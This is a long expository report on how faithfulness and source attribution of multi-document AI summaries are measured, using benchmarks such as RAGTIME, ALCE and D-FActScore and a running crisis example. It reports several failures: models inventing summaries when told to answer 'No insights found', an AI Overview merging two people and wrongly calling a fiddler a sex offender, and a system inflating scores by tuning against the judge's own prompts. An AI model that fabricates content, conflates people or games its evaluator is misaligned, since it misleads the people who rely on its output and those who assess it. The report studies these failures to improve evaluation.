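Min, Lee and colleagues tried to get better labels for their benchmark, MSumBench. One LLM agent generates a case that a summary sentence is faithful, another generates a case that it isn't, and a third evaluates both before a human annotator decides. The annotators' balanced accuracy was 92.8% when measured against labels by two specialists, compared with 80.1% for an earlier benchmark. Agreement among the annotators was still moderate, at 0.58 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. That figure may be too high, because all the annotators saw the same tentative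 verdict from the software.

MSumBench has the same 150 documents in English and in Chinese translation, which makes it useful for anyone with feeds in several languages. Six large models from 2024 scored between 83.5% and 89.4% on faithfulness in English. All six scored about six to eight points lower in Chinese.

### Why many sources are harder than one

Evidence for one statement can be spread over several feeds. For example, only the police log and the land register together show that the Karsa blast was at a railway depot. MiniCheck learns to combine sentences within a document, but it assumes that a single document can support each claim. It checks the documents one at a time and accepts the claim if any of them supports it, so it would reject the claim that the blast was at a railway depot. The MiniCheck paper notes that several documents can be placed together in the model's input,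 but the datasets it studied didn't require this.

Accepting a claim when any one source supports it also hides disagreement between sources. "A drone may have hit a depot" passes because the wire service supports it, and the ministry's denial doesn't affect the result. Like some earlier checkers, MiniCheck doesn't distinguish between a claim that a source contradicts and one that no source mentions, because contradictions, which are common in a crisis, were rare in its test data.

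One remedy is to give an LLM judge all the sources at once, but their order then affects its verdict, even though it has no bearing on whether the summary is faithful. Wan and colleagues rearranged the documents in five datasets so that those most relevant to the summary came first, in the middle or last. On MultiNews, a set of news stories, GPT-4o's balanced accuracy was 52.2% with the articles in their original, random order and 60.0% with the most relevant ones first. The largest change in each of the other four datasets was between 2.4 and 6.0 points. Order also affected the models that write summaries, which were often less faithful to documents in the middle of the input.

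Wan and colleagues recommend checking one document at a time and keeping the highest score, so that document order cannot affect the result. This lowers GPT-4o's balanced accuracy by less than a point on average across their eight datasets, but the results conflict on the two sets of multi-document news. GPT-4o's balanced accuracy rose from 52.2% to 60.0% on MultiNews but fell from 57.4% to 53.0% on DiverseSumm, where the articles about each story contain conflicting information. MiniCheck scored 49.3% on DiverseSumm, no better than guessing. DiverseSumm is the dataset most like a fusion system's feeds, so the recommendation is hard to accept for such systems. A developer could check items singly first, then recheck the rejected claims against several items together in more than one order, but Wan and colleagues did not test this.

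Choosing which passages to give the checker adds another source of error. *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* (Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein, 2025; published at ACL 2026) tested six automatic metrics on stories, court judgments and sets of scientific papers. For each summary sentence, the software retrieves the most similar source sentences, adds some of the surrounding text, and keeps the highest score. On court judgments, the metric AlignScore gave the same summaries an average of 0.36 when it was given only the retrieved sentences and 0.64 when it was also given two sentences on either side. A developer could therefore nearly double a system's score by changing this one setting.

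The researchers also had GPT-4o rewrite the summaries in seven ways that should preserve their meaning, such as using synonyms, simplifying sentences or replacing a statement with an equivalent double negative. A good metric should give both versions the same score. MiniCheck's scores changed least, though it handled the double negatives poorly, while AlignScore's fell sharply on several kinds of rewritten legal summary. For stories and judgments, most metrics also gave lower scores to broad claims that resembled many parts of the source. An example of a broad claim is "Attacks on the port increased during the week", which may matter more to a commander than any single incident.

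Mujahid and colleagues had no human labels for these summaries, so their results can show that a metric is unstable but not which of its scores is right. They also relied on software to confirm that the rewriting had preserved the meaning.

### How faithful are summaries of many documents?

Belem, Maekawa and colleagues (2024), in *From Single to Multi*, gave five models sets of two to ten news articles or conversations and asked for a bulleted summary of one subtopic. On average, up to 45% of the content was hallucinated for news and up to 75% for conversations, under an unusually broad definition of hallucination. The documents came with a list of the points they contained on each subtopic, and a bullet counted as hallucinated if an LLM judge matched it to none of the points on the requested subtopic. True statements about other subtopics and bland opening remarks therefore counted as hallucinations.

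The researchers then read more than 700 bullets themselves, all from summaries of two documents. Fabrications made up 0% to 9% of the errors in news summaries, depending on the model and the task. Between 9% and 37% of the errors misrepresented something in the documents, for example by turning one person's opinion into a general claim. Most of the rest were off topic, repetitive or too general to be useful. Going from two documents to ten hardly changed the hallucination rate for most models, but the summaries missed more of the relevant points.

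Another of their tests is more worrying for a fusion system. They asked about subtopics that the documents did not discuss and told the models to reply "No insights found" in such cases. GPT-4o wrote a summary anyway up to 44% of the time, and GPT-3.5-Turbo up to 79%. An analyst who asks about attacks on a harbour needs the system to say when the feeds contain nothing about them. All five models date from 2024 or before, so these rates are out of date, but the test is easy to repeat on a new model.

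More recently, in 2026, Liu and colleagues tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two Chinese models, though newer models have since appeared. On DiverseSumm, the models' summaries scored between 0.74 and 0.76 for how well the source articles supported them, while summaries written by people scored 0.82. Each score is an average of four metrics, including FActScore, that split a summary into claims.

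The metrics marked about a quarter of what these models wrote as unsupported by the articles. That probably overstates the problem, because they also marked nearly a fifth of what people wrote as unsupported. Some of those claims must be background knowledge or mistakes by the checker, GPT-5.4. The gap of about six points between people and models is better evidence than either rate alone, though GPT-5.4 also graded its own summaries and gave them the highest score of the five.

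Background knowledge can even make human-written summaries score lower than the models'. Among summaries that explain scientific papers to the public, those by people scored 0.69 and those by the models between 0.72 and 0.75, because human writers add helpful explanations that the papers do not contain. The human score recovered when Liu and colleagues let the checker consult the web as well, but it then partly measured factual truth instead of faithfulness.

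The researchers also had each model write an abstract of the paper itself, and they list eight errors in these abstracts. Six either changed a detail, such as giving eight linguistic measures instead of seven, or reversed a finding. The other two added details that are not in the paper.

### What an average leaves out

Claim-level scores are cheap enough to run on every account. Checking 40 claims against 1,000 feed items takes 40,000 checks, which would cost roughly $3 with FaithLens and $510 with GPT-5.2 at the rates Si and colleagues report. The scores also show a reviewer which claim failed, although finding the source behind a claim that passed is a separate task. If the splitter and the checker stay the same, a developer can also use the scores to see whether a new version of the system is better than the last.

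The main objection to averages such as event precision is that they give a wrong date and an invented attack the same weight. Suppose two accounts contain 20 claims each, with one error in each. One gives the wrong date for a meeting, and the other reports a missile strike that never appeared in any feed. Both score 95%. Adding 20 harmless true statements to each account would raise both scores to 97.5% without removing the invented strike.

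One could instead fail any account that contains an unsupported claim. Min, Krishna and colleagues rejected this rule because it gives the same score, zero, to a biography that is mostly right and one that is almost entirely wrong. The rule also makes the judge's mistakes matter more, because one wrongly flagged sentence fails the whole account. The most accurate judge that Zhang and colleagues tested disagreed with a human annotator on 10% to 14% of sentences, depending on the benchmark. If a judge wrongly flags 10% of faithful sentences, and its mistakes are independent, it will fail 57% of faithful eight-sentence accounts (1 − 0.9⁸). A developer who has measured these error rates can correct an average for them, but cannot tell from the rates which accounts the judge has wrongly failed.

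Weighting claims by importance would help, but readers with different jobs would want different weights. It is simpler to use the average to compare versions of a system and to handle the most dangerous errors separately. The software can list every unsupported claim that adds an event, names an attacker or reports deaths, and a person can check those claims against the feeds before anyone acts on the summary.

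## Tracing each claim to the source that supports it

A claim-level score can show that some feed supports a statement without identifying the feed. Attribution means linking a claim to the source passage that supports it. With a link to the hospital's report, a duty officer could check in seconds how many people were injured in Karsa, and an evaluator could grade the link as well as the statement.

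### What a good citation has to do

In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (2023), Rashkin and colleagues define a standard called "attributable to identified sources". A reader must first be able to tell what a statement means, including who it refers to and when. The reader then adds "According to this source" to the start and checks whether the resulting sentence is accurate. In the Karsa example, "According to the wire service, a drone strike is possible" passes, but "According to the wire service, a drone struck a depot" fails.

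Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023) defined two scores for ALCE, a benchmark for text with citations. An entailment model checks the citations. For recall, one of the two scores, it processes all the passages that a statement cites as one text.

Citation recall = statements that their cited passages together entail ÷ all statements

Citation precision = citations that help to support their statement ÷ all citations

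A statement with no citation counts against recall. A citation counts against precision if all the statement's citations together do not support the statement. It also counts against precision if the cited passage is not enough alone and the other citations are enough without it. Suppose "A hospital reported three people injured at South Dock" cites both the hospital (item E) and the social media post (item C). Recall is 1/1 but precision is 1/2, because the post does not support the statement alone and the hospital item does. Despite its name, citation recall does not measure omissions, so a summary that left out the ministry's denial could score 100% on both recall and precision.

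### Judging a whole report

To measure omissions as well, Mayfield, McNamee and colleagues (2024), in *On the Evaluation of Machine-Generated Reports*, proposed a framework called ARGUE. It applies to reports that answer a detailed request from a fixed collection of documents. An assessor first writes nuggets. A nugget is a question and answer that assessors decided a good report should cover, and each answer comes with a list of the documents that contain it. Karsa could have four:

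| Question | Answer | Item |
|---|---|---|
| What happened at North Depot? | A blast | A |
| Has any source raised a drone strike? | A wire service called one possible | D |
| What did the ministry say about an attack? | It denied one | F |
| How many people were injured at South Dock? | Three | E |

The assessor then answers yes-or-no questions about each sentence, such as whether it needs a citation, whether the cited document supports it and whether it answers a nugget. Supported answers raise the score, and wrong or missing citations lower it. A supported sentence that answers no nugget does not lower the score, because Mayfield and colleagues treat nuggets as an assessor's opinion about what matters. This suits a fusion system because its readers may want different information.

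These judgements give two main scores. Sentence support is the share of sentences supported by their citations, and nugget coverage is the share of nuggets that the report answers correctly. F1, the harmonic mean of the two, is high only if both are high. A cautious Karsa report might contain just two correctly cited sentences, one about the blast and one about the injuries. Its support would be 2/2 and its coverage 2/4, for an F1 of 0.67.

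An assessor can also include a question that the documents do not answer. *Seeing Through the MiRAGE* (2025) explains that a report then earns credit for correctly stating that the documents contain no answer. Such a question would catch a system that describes attacks on a harbour when the feeds report none. Belem and colleagues provoked this failure in GPT-4o.

*Auto-ARGUE* (Walden, Mason and colleagues, 2025) uses an LLM judge to answer most of the yes-or-no questions. It also distinguishes OR nuggets, which require only one of their listed answers, from AND nuggets, which require all of them. If one feed reports three dead and another eleven, an AND nugget would require the report to give both figures. An OR nugget would give full credit for either figure, so a system could leave out the disagreement without penalty.

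### The RAGTIME results

RAGTIME is the largest public test of this kind on news in several languages. It is part of TREC, a long-running series of evaluations for search systems. *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track* (Lawrie, MacAvaney and colleagues, 2026) describes a collection of about four million news stories from 2021 to 2024, with a million each in Arabic, Chinese, English and Russian. Systems received requests in English, such as one from an archaeologist who wanted theories about how Machu Picchu was built, and had to write cited reports in English. Thirteen groups, including the organisers, submitted 61 runs, each consisting of one system's full set of reports.

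Assessors from NIST, the American standards institute, did most of the grading for reports of up to 2,000 characters. For each of 34 requests, they read documents that the systems had found or cited, noted the useful facts in English and wrote an average of 16 nuggets. They then checked the reports against the nuggets and the cited documents. Only 9,485 of 24,399 sentences mentioned a nugget. Auto-ARGUE, with a Llama 3 model as judge, scored the same reports, so its scores can be compared with the assessors'.

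| Run in the multilingual task | Nugget coverage, people | Nugget coverage, Auto-ARGUE | Sentence support, people | Sentence support, Auto-ARGUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| las_ag_round_robin | 23.2% | 42.6% | 31.2% | 73.2% |
| extractive_rag (the organisers' own) | 22.7% | 49.8% | 55.0% | 77.1% |
| cru-ablR-PlaidX- | 17.8% | 34.7% | 64.3% | 93.4% |
| hltime-gpt5.searcher | 17.6% | 50.0% | 33.8% | 66.0% |
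| cru-ablR- | 17.4% | 36.2% | 55.9% | 96.1% |

The table includes the best run on each of the four scores. Even the best run covered less than a quarter of the nuggets according to people, partly because a nugget counts only if the sentence that answers it also passes the citation check. One bad citation can therefore lower both a system's support and coverage scores. The two scores can also differ widely. In a separate English-only task, one run had 97.1% support according to Auto-ARGUE, but people found that it covered none of the nuggets.

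In Lawrie and colleagues' human scoring, more than a third of the sentences in the best run failed. These scores don't support their conclusion that citation accuracy is quickly becoming a solved problem for systems with reasonable checks. Some of the failures may come from a strict scoring rule, but Auto-ARGUE applies the same rule and passed nearly all of that run's sentences.

Auto-ARGUE is more useful for ranking systems than for measuring them. Kendall's tau, which measures agreement between two rankings from −1 to 1, was 0.663 between Auto-ARGUE and human raters for sentence support and 0.549 for nugget coverage. If there are no ties, they put about 83% and 77% of pairs of runs in the same order. Agreement fell to 0.521 and 0.417 on a measure that discounts swaps between nearly equal runs, so near-ties don't explain the disagreement. A buyer who chose between two systems by Auto-ARGUE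 score would fairly often pick the one that people rated lower.

The human scores are also incomplete. Grading the citations required judgements on 25,032 sentence-document pairs, but an assignment error left 7,961 of them, nearly a third, without a human label. The organisers used GPT-5 Mini to label those pairs. On a balanced sample of 1,000 pairs that people had judged, the model had a precision of 0.815 and a recall of 0.814. If half of that sample was supported, the model wrongly accepted about 18% of the unsupported pairs. With the same error rates, its precision would drop to about 65% on a set where only 30% of pairs were supported.

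Lawrie and colleagues also recalculated the scores with every missing pair counted as unsupported, and then with every missing pair counted as supported. The published support scores had a correlation of 0.98 with the first version and only 0.21 with the second, which they take as a sign that GPT-5 Mini judged strictly. But the model's precision and recall on the sample were nearly equal, so it accepted about as many of those pairs as people did. Either the missing pairs had unusually poor citations, or the model judged them more strictly than it judged the sample. If it was stricter, the true support scores would be higher than the published ones.

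The published human F1 scores are probably wrong too. The organisers' run has 22.7% coverage and 55.0% support, which would give an F1 of about 0.32, but the overview lists 0.145. Averaging over requests can lower the score somewhat, but the other runs' scores are also a little under half the expected value, as if the factor of two had been left out of the formula. That omission would not change the ranking.

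### When a sentence needs two sources

RAGTIME counts a sentence as supported only if each document the sentence cites fully supports it on its own. The faithful summary of the Karsa feeds scores poorly under this rule.

| Sentence in the faithful summary | Cites | ALCE | RAGTIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police logged a blast at Karsa's North Depot, and local news reported a depot fire of unknown cause. | A, B | Supported | Not supported |
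| A wire service citing local media raised a possible drone strike, and a ministry denied any attack. | D, F | Supported | Not supported |
| A hospital reported three people injured in a separate fire at South Dock. | E | Supported | Supported |

ALCE gives the summary 3/3 for citation recall and 5/5 for citation precision. Under RAGTIME's rule, its sentence support is 1/3, and nugget coverage falls to 1/4 because only the answer about the injuries is in a sentence that passes. The summary contains no errors, and it could score 100% on both sentence support and nugget coverage if the writer split each of the first two sentences in two.

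Splitting a claim into separate sentences does not always help. The conclusion that the Karsa blast hit a railway depot depends on both the police log and the land register. A writer can report the two facts separately and leave the reader to connect them, but the conclusion itself still fails, however it is worded, because neither source supports it alone.

In NeuCLIR 2024, the pilot that preceded RAGTIME, assessors marked each citation as giving full, partial or no support, and a sentence could cite up to two documents. Nobody checked whether two documents that each gave partial support together supported the whole sentence. Lawrie, MacAvaney and colleagues (2025), in *Overview of the TREC 2024 NeuCLIR Track*, call this a limitation of the process, in which an assessor judged all the sentences that cited one document before moving on to the next. RAGTIME kept this process but required each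 cited document to support the whole sentence. Its organisers rejected partial support because a "partial" label does not record which part of the sentence lacks support.

The strict rule has three advantages. A reader can open any one of the citations and find the whole claim there. A system gains nothing by padding its citations with loosely related documents. Assessors can also check each source separately, so a sentence that cites a Chinese and a Russian article doesn't need one assessor who reads both languages, or two who confer.

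Checking each source separately also helps a fusion system catch merged events, because a merged event combines details from different sources and usually no single source supports it. Suppose a summary says "A depot fire injured three people" and cites a local news item that mentions the fire and a hospital item that mentions three injured people. A careless checker who reads the two items as one text could accept the sentence. A correct judge who checks each item alone will always reject it, because neither item says the fire injured anyone.

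The rule also rejects the railway depot claim, because it can't distinguish a valid combination of sources from a false one. Fusion systems are meant to combine sources, but the rule favors those that avoid doing so. Four of the nine groups in the multilingual task submitted short reports with almost exactly one citation per sentence, although the rule may not be the reason. Citing a corroborating source can even make a sentence fail. For example, a sentence that gives the exact time of a blast passes with one source that supports it, but fails if it also cites a second source that confirms the blast but not the time.

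Mayfield and colleagues anticipated that some facts would be spread over several documents, and suggested that later versions could accept combinations of documents as support. For a fusion system, an evaluator could apply the strict rule first, then list the sentences that are supported only by combining sources. That list would include useful inferences as well as separate events merged by mistake, and would be short enough for a person to check.

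### Citing afterwards or writing from cited claims

A system can write its summary first and then search for a source for each sentence, but the search may find a source that merely resembles a sentence the model made up. The system can instead collect claims with their sources first and write the summary only from those.

*Attributable by Construction* (Guan, 2026) describes CAMS, which takes the second approach. A language model splits each document into atomic claims and copies out the words that support each one. Ordinary software then finds those words in the document and records their position. If it can't find a close match, it drops the claim. CAMS uses software to find the positions because language models are bad at reporting positions in a text but good at copying from it.

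Next, the system groups claims from different documents that say the same thing. An entailment model must confirm that each claim implies the other, because claims with different meanings can have similar wording, such as "30 killed" and "47 killed". Without that check, the precision of the grouping fell from 90% to 71%. The system also marks pairs of claims that contradict each other. It then selects the groups to include, and the language model must end each sentence it writes with the labels of the groups that sentence draws on. A final check compares every sentence, and every separate fact within it, with the cited words. The system attempts up to two repairs and deletes whatever still fails.

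Guan compared CAMS with prompting a model once for a cited summary, and with Attribute First, an earlier method that selects source passages before writing.

| Measure | Single prompt | Attribute First | CAMS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citation precision | 59% | 76% | 84% |
| Citation recall | 70% | 78% | 81% |
| Sources found for facts that appear in several documents | Not reported | 38% | 64% |
| Conflicts between sources that the summary reports | 18% | 22% | 61% |
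| Claims that people judged fully supported | 68% | 82% | 89% |
| Average time for a person to check a claim | 31 seconds | 14 seconds | 9 seconds |

The third row is based on 450 facts, each with known support in at least two documents. A system could find more of these supporting sources by citing documents indiscriminately, so Guan tested one that always added a second source. It found 57% of the sources, but only 55% of its citations were correct, compared with 75% for CAMS. Without grouping, the share of sources CAMS found fell from 64% to 31%, so the gain comes from recognising that two documents report the same fact.

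The figures on conflicts between sources matter most for a crisis. They come from DiverseSumm, whose stories average ten articles each. A conflict counted as included only if the summary stated both sides and credited each to a document that asserted it. CAMS still left out 39% of conflicts, but the single prompt left out 82%, usually by giving one version as if the sources agreed.

Guan also tested whether the order matters by changing CAMS to add citations after writing, with everything else kept the same. This version's citation precision was 79%, only five points lower than that of the original CAMS, so most of CAMS's advantage over the single prompt does not come from citing first. However, 11% of its sentences had no citation, and the later search tended to find a single matching group instead of all the evidence behind a sentence.

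CAMS guarantees only that every sentence leads to specific words in a specific document, not that those words support it. The model could copy "a bomb went off at the station" out of "Police denied that a bomb went off at the station", and the software would find an exact match. The people in Guan's timing study would have missed such an error because they saw only the cited words and could not open the rest of the article. Intelligence readers should see at least the surrounding sentences, so checking would take them more than nine seconds.

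CAMS costs about eight times as much as a single prompt and takes 65 seconds longer per summary. By Guan's figures, a reader who checks three claims saves enough time to make up for the delay. The main test used English news with an average of 2.8 articles per summary, so it is weak evidence of how well the grouping would work on thousands of items in several languages.

### When a system knows the test

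Crucible, another system that writes from cited claims, borrows its method from the evaluators. *Incorporating Q&A Nuggets into Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Dietz, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how it writes its own nuggets from the documents it finds, looks for a passage that answers each one, and turns the passage into a sentence with exactly one citation. Before choosing sentences for the report, Crucible can also check them with the same prompts as Auto-ARGUE and discard those that fail. On NeuCLIR 2024, this step raised the share of citations that Auto-ARGUE accepted from 59.5% to 93.2%. Crucible's developers, who work closely with Auto-ARGUE's, warn that the improvement may be circular.

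In *Insider Knowledge* (Dietz, Li and colleagues, 2026), the same group measured how much such knowledge can inflate scores. Filtering with the judge's prompts improved citation support by a relative 18% to 20%. In another test, they gave Crucible the assessors' nuggets, as if it had guessed them perfectly, and nugget coverage rose by 44% to 59%. With both advantages, Crucible scored between 0.97 and 0.99 on every measure, including the share of sentences that contained relevant facts. When the researchers themselves compared one of these reports with one from the ordinary version, they could not agree on which had more relevant facts.

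RAGTIME provides a larger check against human judgement. Ten runs with names beginning "cru-" appear to be versions of Crucible. Auto-ARGUE scored nine of them between 82.7% and 96.1% for sentence support, but their scores based mostly on human judgement were between 48.7% and 64.3%. These were still among the best human scores in the task, so the method does seem to produce better citations, although the tenth run scored only 20.6%. The lead over other systems was also smaller under human judgement. For example, the run cru-ablR- was 19 points ahead of the organisers' run under Auto-ARGUE but less than one point ahead when people judged it.

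RAGTIME's assessors wrote the nuggets after the reports came in, so no team could have copied them. Writing nuggets by hand takes a great deal of work, and a developer preparing for a new crisis every month would want software to do it. In *DoGMaTiQ*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a system that writes questions and answers from documents, merges duplicates and keeps the 20 most important. Rankings based on these nuggets had a Kendall's tau of 0.734 with rankings based on human-written ones, but only 0.505 with rankings from fully manual grading. To reduce circularity, they wrote the nuggets with a model from a different family than the judge.

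In their method, a language model removes any answer that seems implausible or contradicts the others in the set, which would be harmful in a crisis. If nine feeds report three dead and one reports eleven, the software could delete the eleven, and a summary that left out that figure would get full marks. RAGTIME's nuggets have a related weakness, because the organisers marked all of them as OR nuggets. An evaluator of a fusion system should write AND nuggets for disputed facts, hide all the nuggets from the developers, and have people grade a sample of the reports.

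### What a correct citation leaves open

Even a perfect citation score would not show that the sources are right. Mayfield and colleagues assume that the documents are truthful, and Guan notes that attribution does not guarantee truth. In the West Midlands case, a summary could have correctly cited the intelligence manager's email for a match against West Ham that never took place.

A citation also doesn't show that a source is current. A link to the Karsa hospital's first count remains a correct citation even if the hospital later lowers the number. Software can reduce the risk of relying on outdated reports by displaying when each cited item arrived and searching for later items from the same source, but neither ALCE nor ARGUE's two main scores require these steps.

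Several citations can also give a false impression of agreement. Citing both Karsa items that mention a drone could do this, because they may share one origin. CAMS could make the problem worse because it treats the number of documents that contain a claim as a sign of its importance. A rumour that ten outlets copied is therefore more likely to reach the summary than a police log that nobody repeated. To find out whether two citations are independent, someone has to trace where each cited document got its information.

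## When separate people or incidents are merged into one

Suppose a Karsa depot catches fire, and a different fire, at South Dock, injures three people. A summary of the Karsa feeds reads, "A Karsa depot caught fire. Three people were injured." A checker that grades each claim separately gives the summary 2 out of 2, because local news reported the depot fire and a hospital reported three injured people. But almost every reader will conclude that the depot fire injured three people, which no source reported.

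Citations don't solve this problem. RAGTIME's strict rule rejects "A depot fire injured three people" but accepts the two-sentence version, because each sentence has a source that fully supports it. A system that writes short sentences with one citation each can therefore merge events without losing points.

### People who share a name

Chiang and Lee (2024) demonstrated this problem using generated biographies in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*. They collected 500 names from Wikipedia that each belong to several people (4.6 on average) and called the collection AmbigBio. For each name, software retrieved five Wikipedia passages and a language model wrote a biography from them. One model wrote that Dick Hanley was born in 1936 and died in 1970. The birth year is that of a swimmer, and the death year is that of a man known for American football. The biography's FActScore, the share of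 its claims that the source supports, was 100% because Wikipedia supports every fact in it.

Their revised metric, D-FActScore, has four steps:

1. A language model splits the text into atomic claims, as in FActScore.
2. It sorts the claims into groups. Two claims go into the same group if a reader with no other knowledge might think they concern the same person.
3. For each group, the software looks for the one person whose Wikipedia page supports the most claims.
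4. It checks every claim in the group against that page alone.

D-FActScore = claims supported by the page matched to their group ÷ all claims

A biography of "John Hemming" that merged three men into one scored 100% on FActScore and 71% on D-FActScore. D-FActScore does not penalize a text that openly describes two people with the same name, because the text's claims form two groups and each group has its own page.

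Annotators scored 100 biographies from each of three models.

| Model | FActScore | D-FActScore | People a reader would think the text describes | People whose facts it contains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 98.3% | 92.1% | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| Llama-13b-chat | 94.8% | 78.4% | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| Tulu-v2-13b-dpo | 91.9% | 83.2% | 1.3 | 1.7 |

These models are very old, so their error rates are out of date. The gap in FActScore follows from how the metric is defined and would exist for any model. It can also reverse a ranking. Llama scored 2.9 points higher than Tulu on FActScore because it copied more from the passages, but 4.8 points lower on D-FActScore because it was worse at telling people apart.

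An automated version of D-FActScore ranked the three models in the same order as the annotators. For Llama, however, the gap between the two scores was only 8.9 points with automated scoring, compared with 16.4 with human scoring, so the automated version missed nearly half of the effect. Chiang and Lee also point out that citation recall has the same weakness as FActScore. Their experiment couldn't show this because the models cited so badly that citation recall was only 55% to 73%.

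An AI summary that confused two people has already harmed one of them. CKOM reports that a First Nation north of Halifax cancelled a concert by the Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac after seeing a Google AI summary that wrongly called him a sex offender. The First Nation later apologised, and MacIsaac sued Google. According to Unpublished's *Ashley MacIsaac sues Google for $1.5M over AI Overview sex-crime mixup*, the offences were those of a Newfoundland man with the same surname. MacIsaac has not yet proved his allegations in court. Forrester's *Accurate Facts Can Still Produce A False AI Answer* (2026) calls such errors entity conflation and reports that two German courts now treat AI answers as the platform's own speech.

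### From people to events

An evaluator could adapt D-FActScore to events. In the Karsa summary, the two claims form one group because a reader would connect them. If the software matches that group to the depot incident, "three people were injured" fails and the score drops from 2/2 to 1/2.

This works only if somebody has already sorted the reports by event. Chiang and Lee acknowledge that their method needs a source divided by entity. Wikipedia has a separate page for each person, but feeds arrive unsorted. If the sorting wrongly puts the hospital's report with the depot reports, the injury claim passes again. An evaluator should not check a summary with the fusion system's own grouping, because any grouping mistake would affect both the summary and the check.

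Even correct sorting doesn't reveal a false connection between two true claims. Chiang and Lee give the example of a sentence saying that Tokyo has 14 million people because Mount Fuji is Japan's highest mountain. Both facts are true, but the mountain's height doesn't explain the city's population.

The order of the claims can mislead too. Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025) tested this in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, using correct summaries of television episodes and books. A language model split each summary into events, software shuffled them, and the model then rewrote the shuffled list as a continuous story. The story kept every event, but an effect could now come before its cause.

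The researchers measured how often a checker scores a correct summary above a shuffled one, where guessing gives 50%. FActScore, which splits a summary into pieces and checks each one, reached 50.5% with GPT-4o-mini as its checker. The same model reached 64.2% when it judged the whole summary at once, the best result of any checker they tested, so splitting the text had removed information that the model could partly use. A new method that also checks the order of events did more than 8% better than earlier piece-by-piece methods.

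Better splitting might recover some of the lost connections. *VeriFact* (2025) examined 451 facts that software had extracted from models' answers and found that the software often dropped conditions, comparisons and links of time or cause between sentences. But *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, found no published criterion that guarantees that splitting a claim preserves its truth. A developer who uses claim-level scores should also show a judge the whole summary, ask what a reader would conclude about each incident, and check those conclusions against the feeds.

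### Grouping reports by event

Event coreference is the task of deciding which mentions in different documents refer to the same event. A mention is a word or phrase such as "the blast". Researchers mostly use two English datasets. ECB+ has 982 news articles on 43 topics, with 6,833 event mentions. The Gun Violence Corpus has 510 texts, all about shootings, with 7,298 mentions.

B-cubed, a common score for this task, calculates precision and recall for each item, then averages each measure over all items. An item's precision is the share of items in its group that really belong with it. Its recall is the share of all items that belong with it that were placed in its group. Each item counts as belonging with itself.

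For Karsa, assume that the blast and the depot fire were one incident, and that the social media post, the wire service and the ministry all referred to it. The correct grouping then puts A, B, C, D and F together and leaves E, the South Dock fire, on its own. If a system puts all six in one group, each depot item is about the same incident as five of the six items, counting itself, while E matches only itself.

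Precision = (5 × 5/6 + 1 × 1/6) ÷ 6 = 26/36 ≈ 0.72

Recall is 1.00, because the system separated nothing that belonged together, and F1 is 0.84. That score looks respectable even though the system made the one mistake that matters, which wrongly places three injured people at the scene of a suspected drone strike.

Papers usually report B-cubed with two other measures, MUC and CEAFe. MUC is based on how many links one would have to add or remove to turn the system's groups into the correct ones. CEAFe pairs each of the system's groups with at most one correct group and scores the overlap. CoNLL F1 is the average of the three measures' F1 scores.

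| System's grouping of the Karsa items | MUC F1 | B-cubed F1 | CEAFe F1 | CoNLL F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six together | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.61 | 0.78 |
| A alone; B, C, D and F together; E alone | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| Every item alone | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.28 |

In the second row, the system treats the blast and the depot fire as two incidents. This mistake is much less dangerous because the system still places the injured people at South Dock, but the B-cubed score is only 0.01 higher than in the first row, and the MUC score is higher for the merge.

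Events with a single mention can also inflate scores. They make up 623 of the 805 events in the ECB+ test set, so a program that linked nothing would get a B-cubed F1 of 0.62. Zhukova, Ruas and colleagues (2026), in *Piecing Together Cross-Document Coreference Resolution Datasets*, exclude such events from their scores for this reason. In the Karsa case, that exclusion would remove E, and the system that merged everything would score a perfect 1.00. An evaluator of a fusion system should keep single-mention events in the score and also list every group that combines two incidents, so that a person can see which details moved from one to the other.

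### How well language models do it

Language models that are good at grouping varied news can fail when the events are alike. *Argument-Centric Causal Intervention Method for Mitigating Bias in Cross-Document Event Coreference Resolution* (2025) compares two older language models with ACCI, a smaller system trained for the task. These are its B-cubed results, out of 100:

| System | ECB+ precision | ECB+ recall | Gun Violence precision | Gun Violence recall |
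|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 78.6 | 81.0 | 35.4 | 82.6 |
| Llama | 73.2 | 82.7 | 38.1 | 89.5 |
| ACCI | 84.4 | 89.2 | 85.0 | 88.3 |

The paper also reports a higher ECB+ score for ACCI, but that version chose its candidate pairs with an "oracle", which normally means a step with access to the right answers.

On the Gun Violence Corpus, the two language models merged far too many separate events. For an average mention, nearly two-thirds of the mentions in its group belonged to other events. MUC scores barely reflect this. Llama's F1 on that corpus is 88.8 under MUC but 37.9 under CEAFe, and its MUC F1 is higher there than on ECB+, where it is 80.1.

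The likely cause is that reports of different shootings use the same words. Zhukova and colleagues found that one main word, such as "shooting", covers an average of 16.48 different events in the Gun Violence Corpus, compared with 2.22 in ECB+. A crisis with many similar attacks resembles the Gun Violence Corpus more than ECB+, so a vendor's score on ECB+ is poor evidence of how well a fusion system would perform in one.

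The test also put the language models at a disadvantage, because the prompt gave them only two sentences at a time, without the rest of either article. More text might not have helped, though. *RadTimeline* (2026) describes a 2024 study in which GPT-4 did worse with whole documents than with only the sentences that mentioned the events.

Newer models are much better. Wen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Single- to Cross-Document*, asked models whether two events in different Chinese news articles were the same. GPT-5.2-Pro was right 96.4% of the time, Claude 4.5 Opus 93.3% and Gemini 3 Pro 91.0%. Stronger models have appeared since. The smaller models tested did far worse, with 74.0% for Claude 4.5 Haiku and 73.3% for Qwen3-8B. This matters to police forces that want to run a model on their own machines.

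The questions were harder than average because Wen and colleagues favoured pairs that models such as GPT-4o had initially got wrong. Language models produced the labels, and Claude 4.5 Opus settled disputes, which may have raised its own score. People then reviewed every question.

Software that judges 96.4% of pairs correctly can still group reports badly. Suppose 1,000 reports cover 100 incidents, with ten reports per incident. Then 4,500 pairs belong together and 495,000 don't. If the software is wrong about 3.6% of each, it makes about 18,000 false links and 4,300 correct ones. A real feed would produce far fewer false links, because most of its pairs describe obviously different events and are much easier to judge than those in the test. On a night of many similar strikes, however, a large share of the pairs would be hard.

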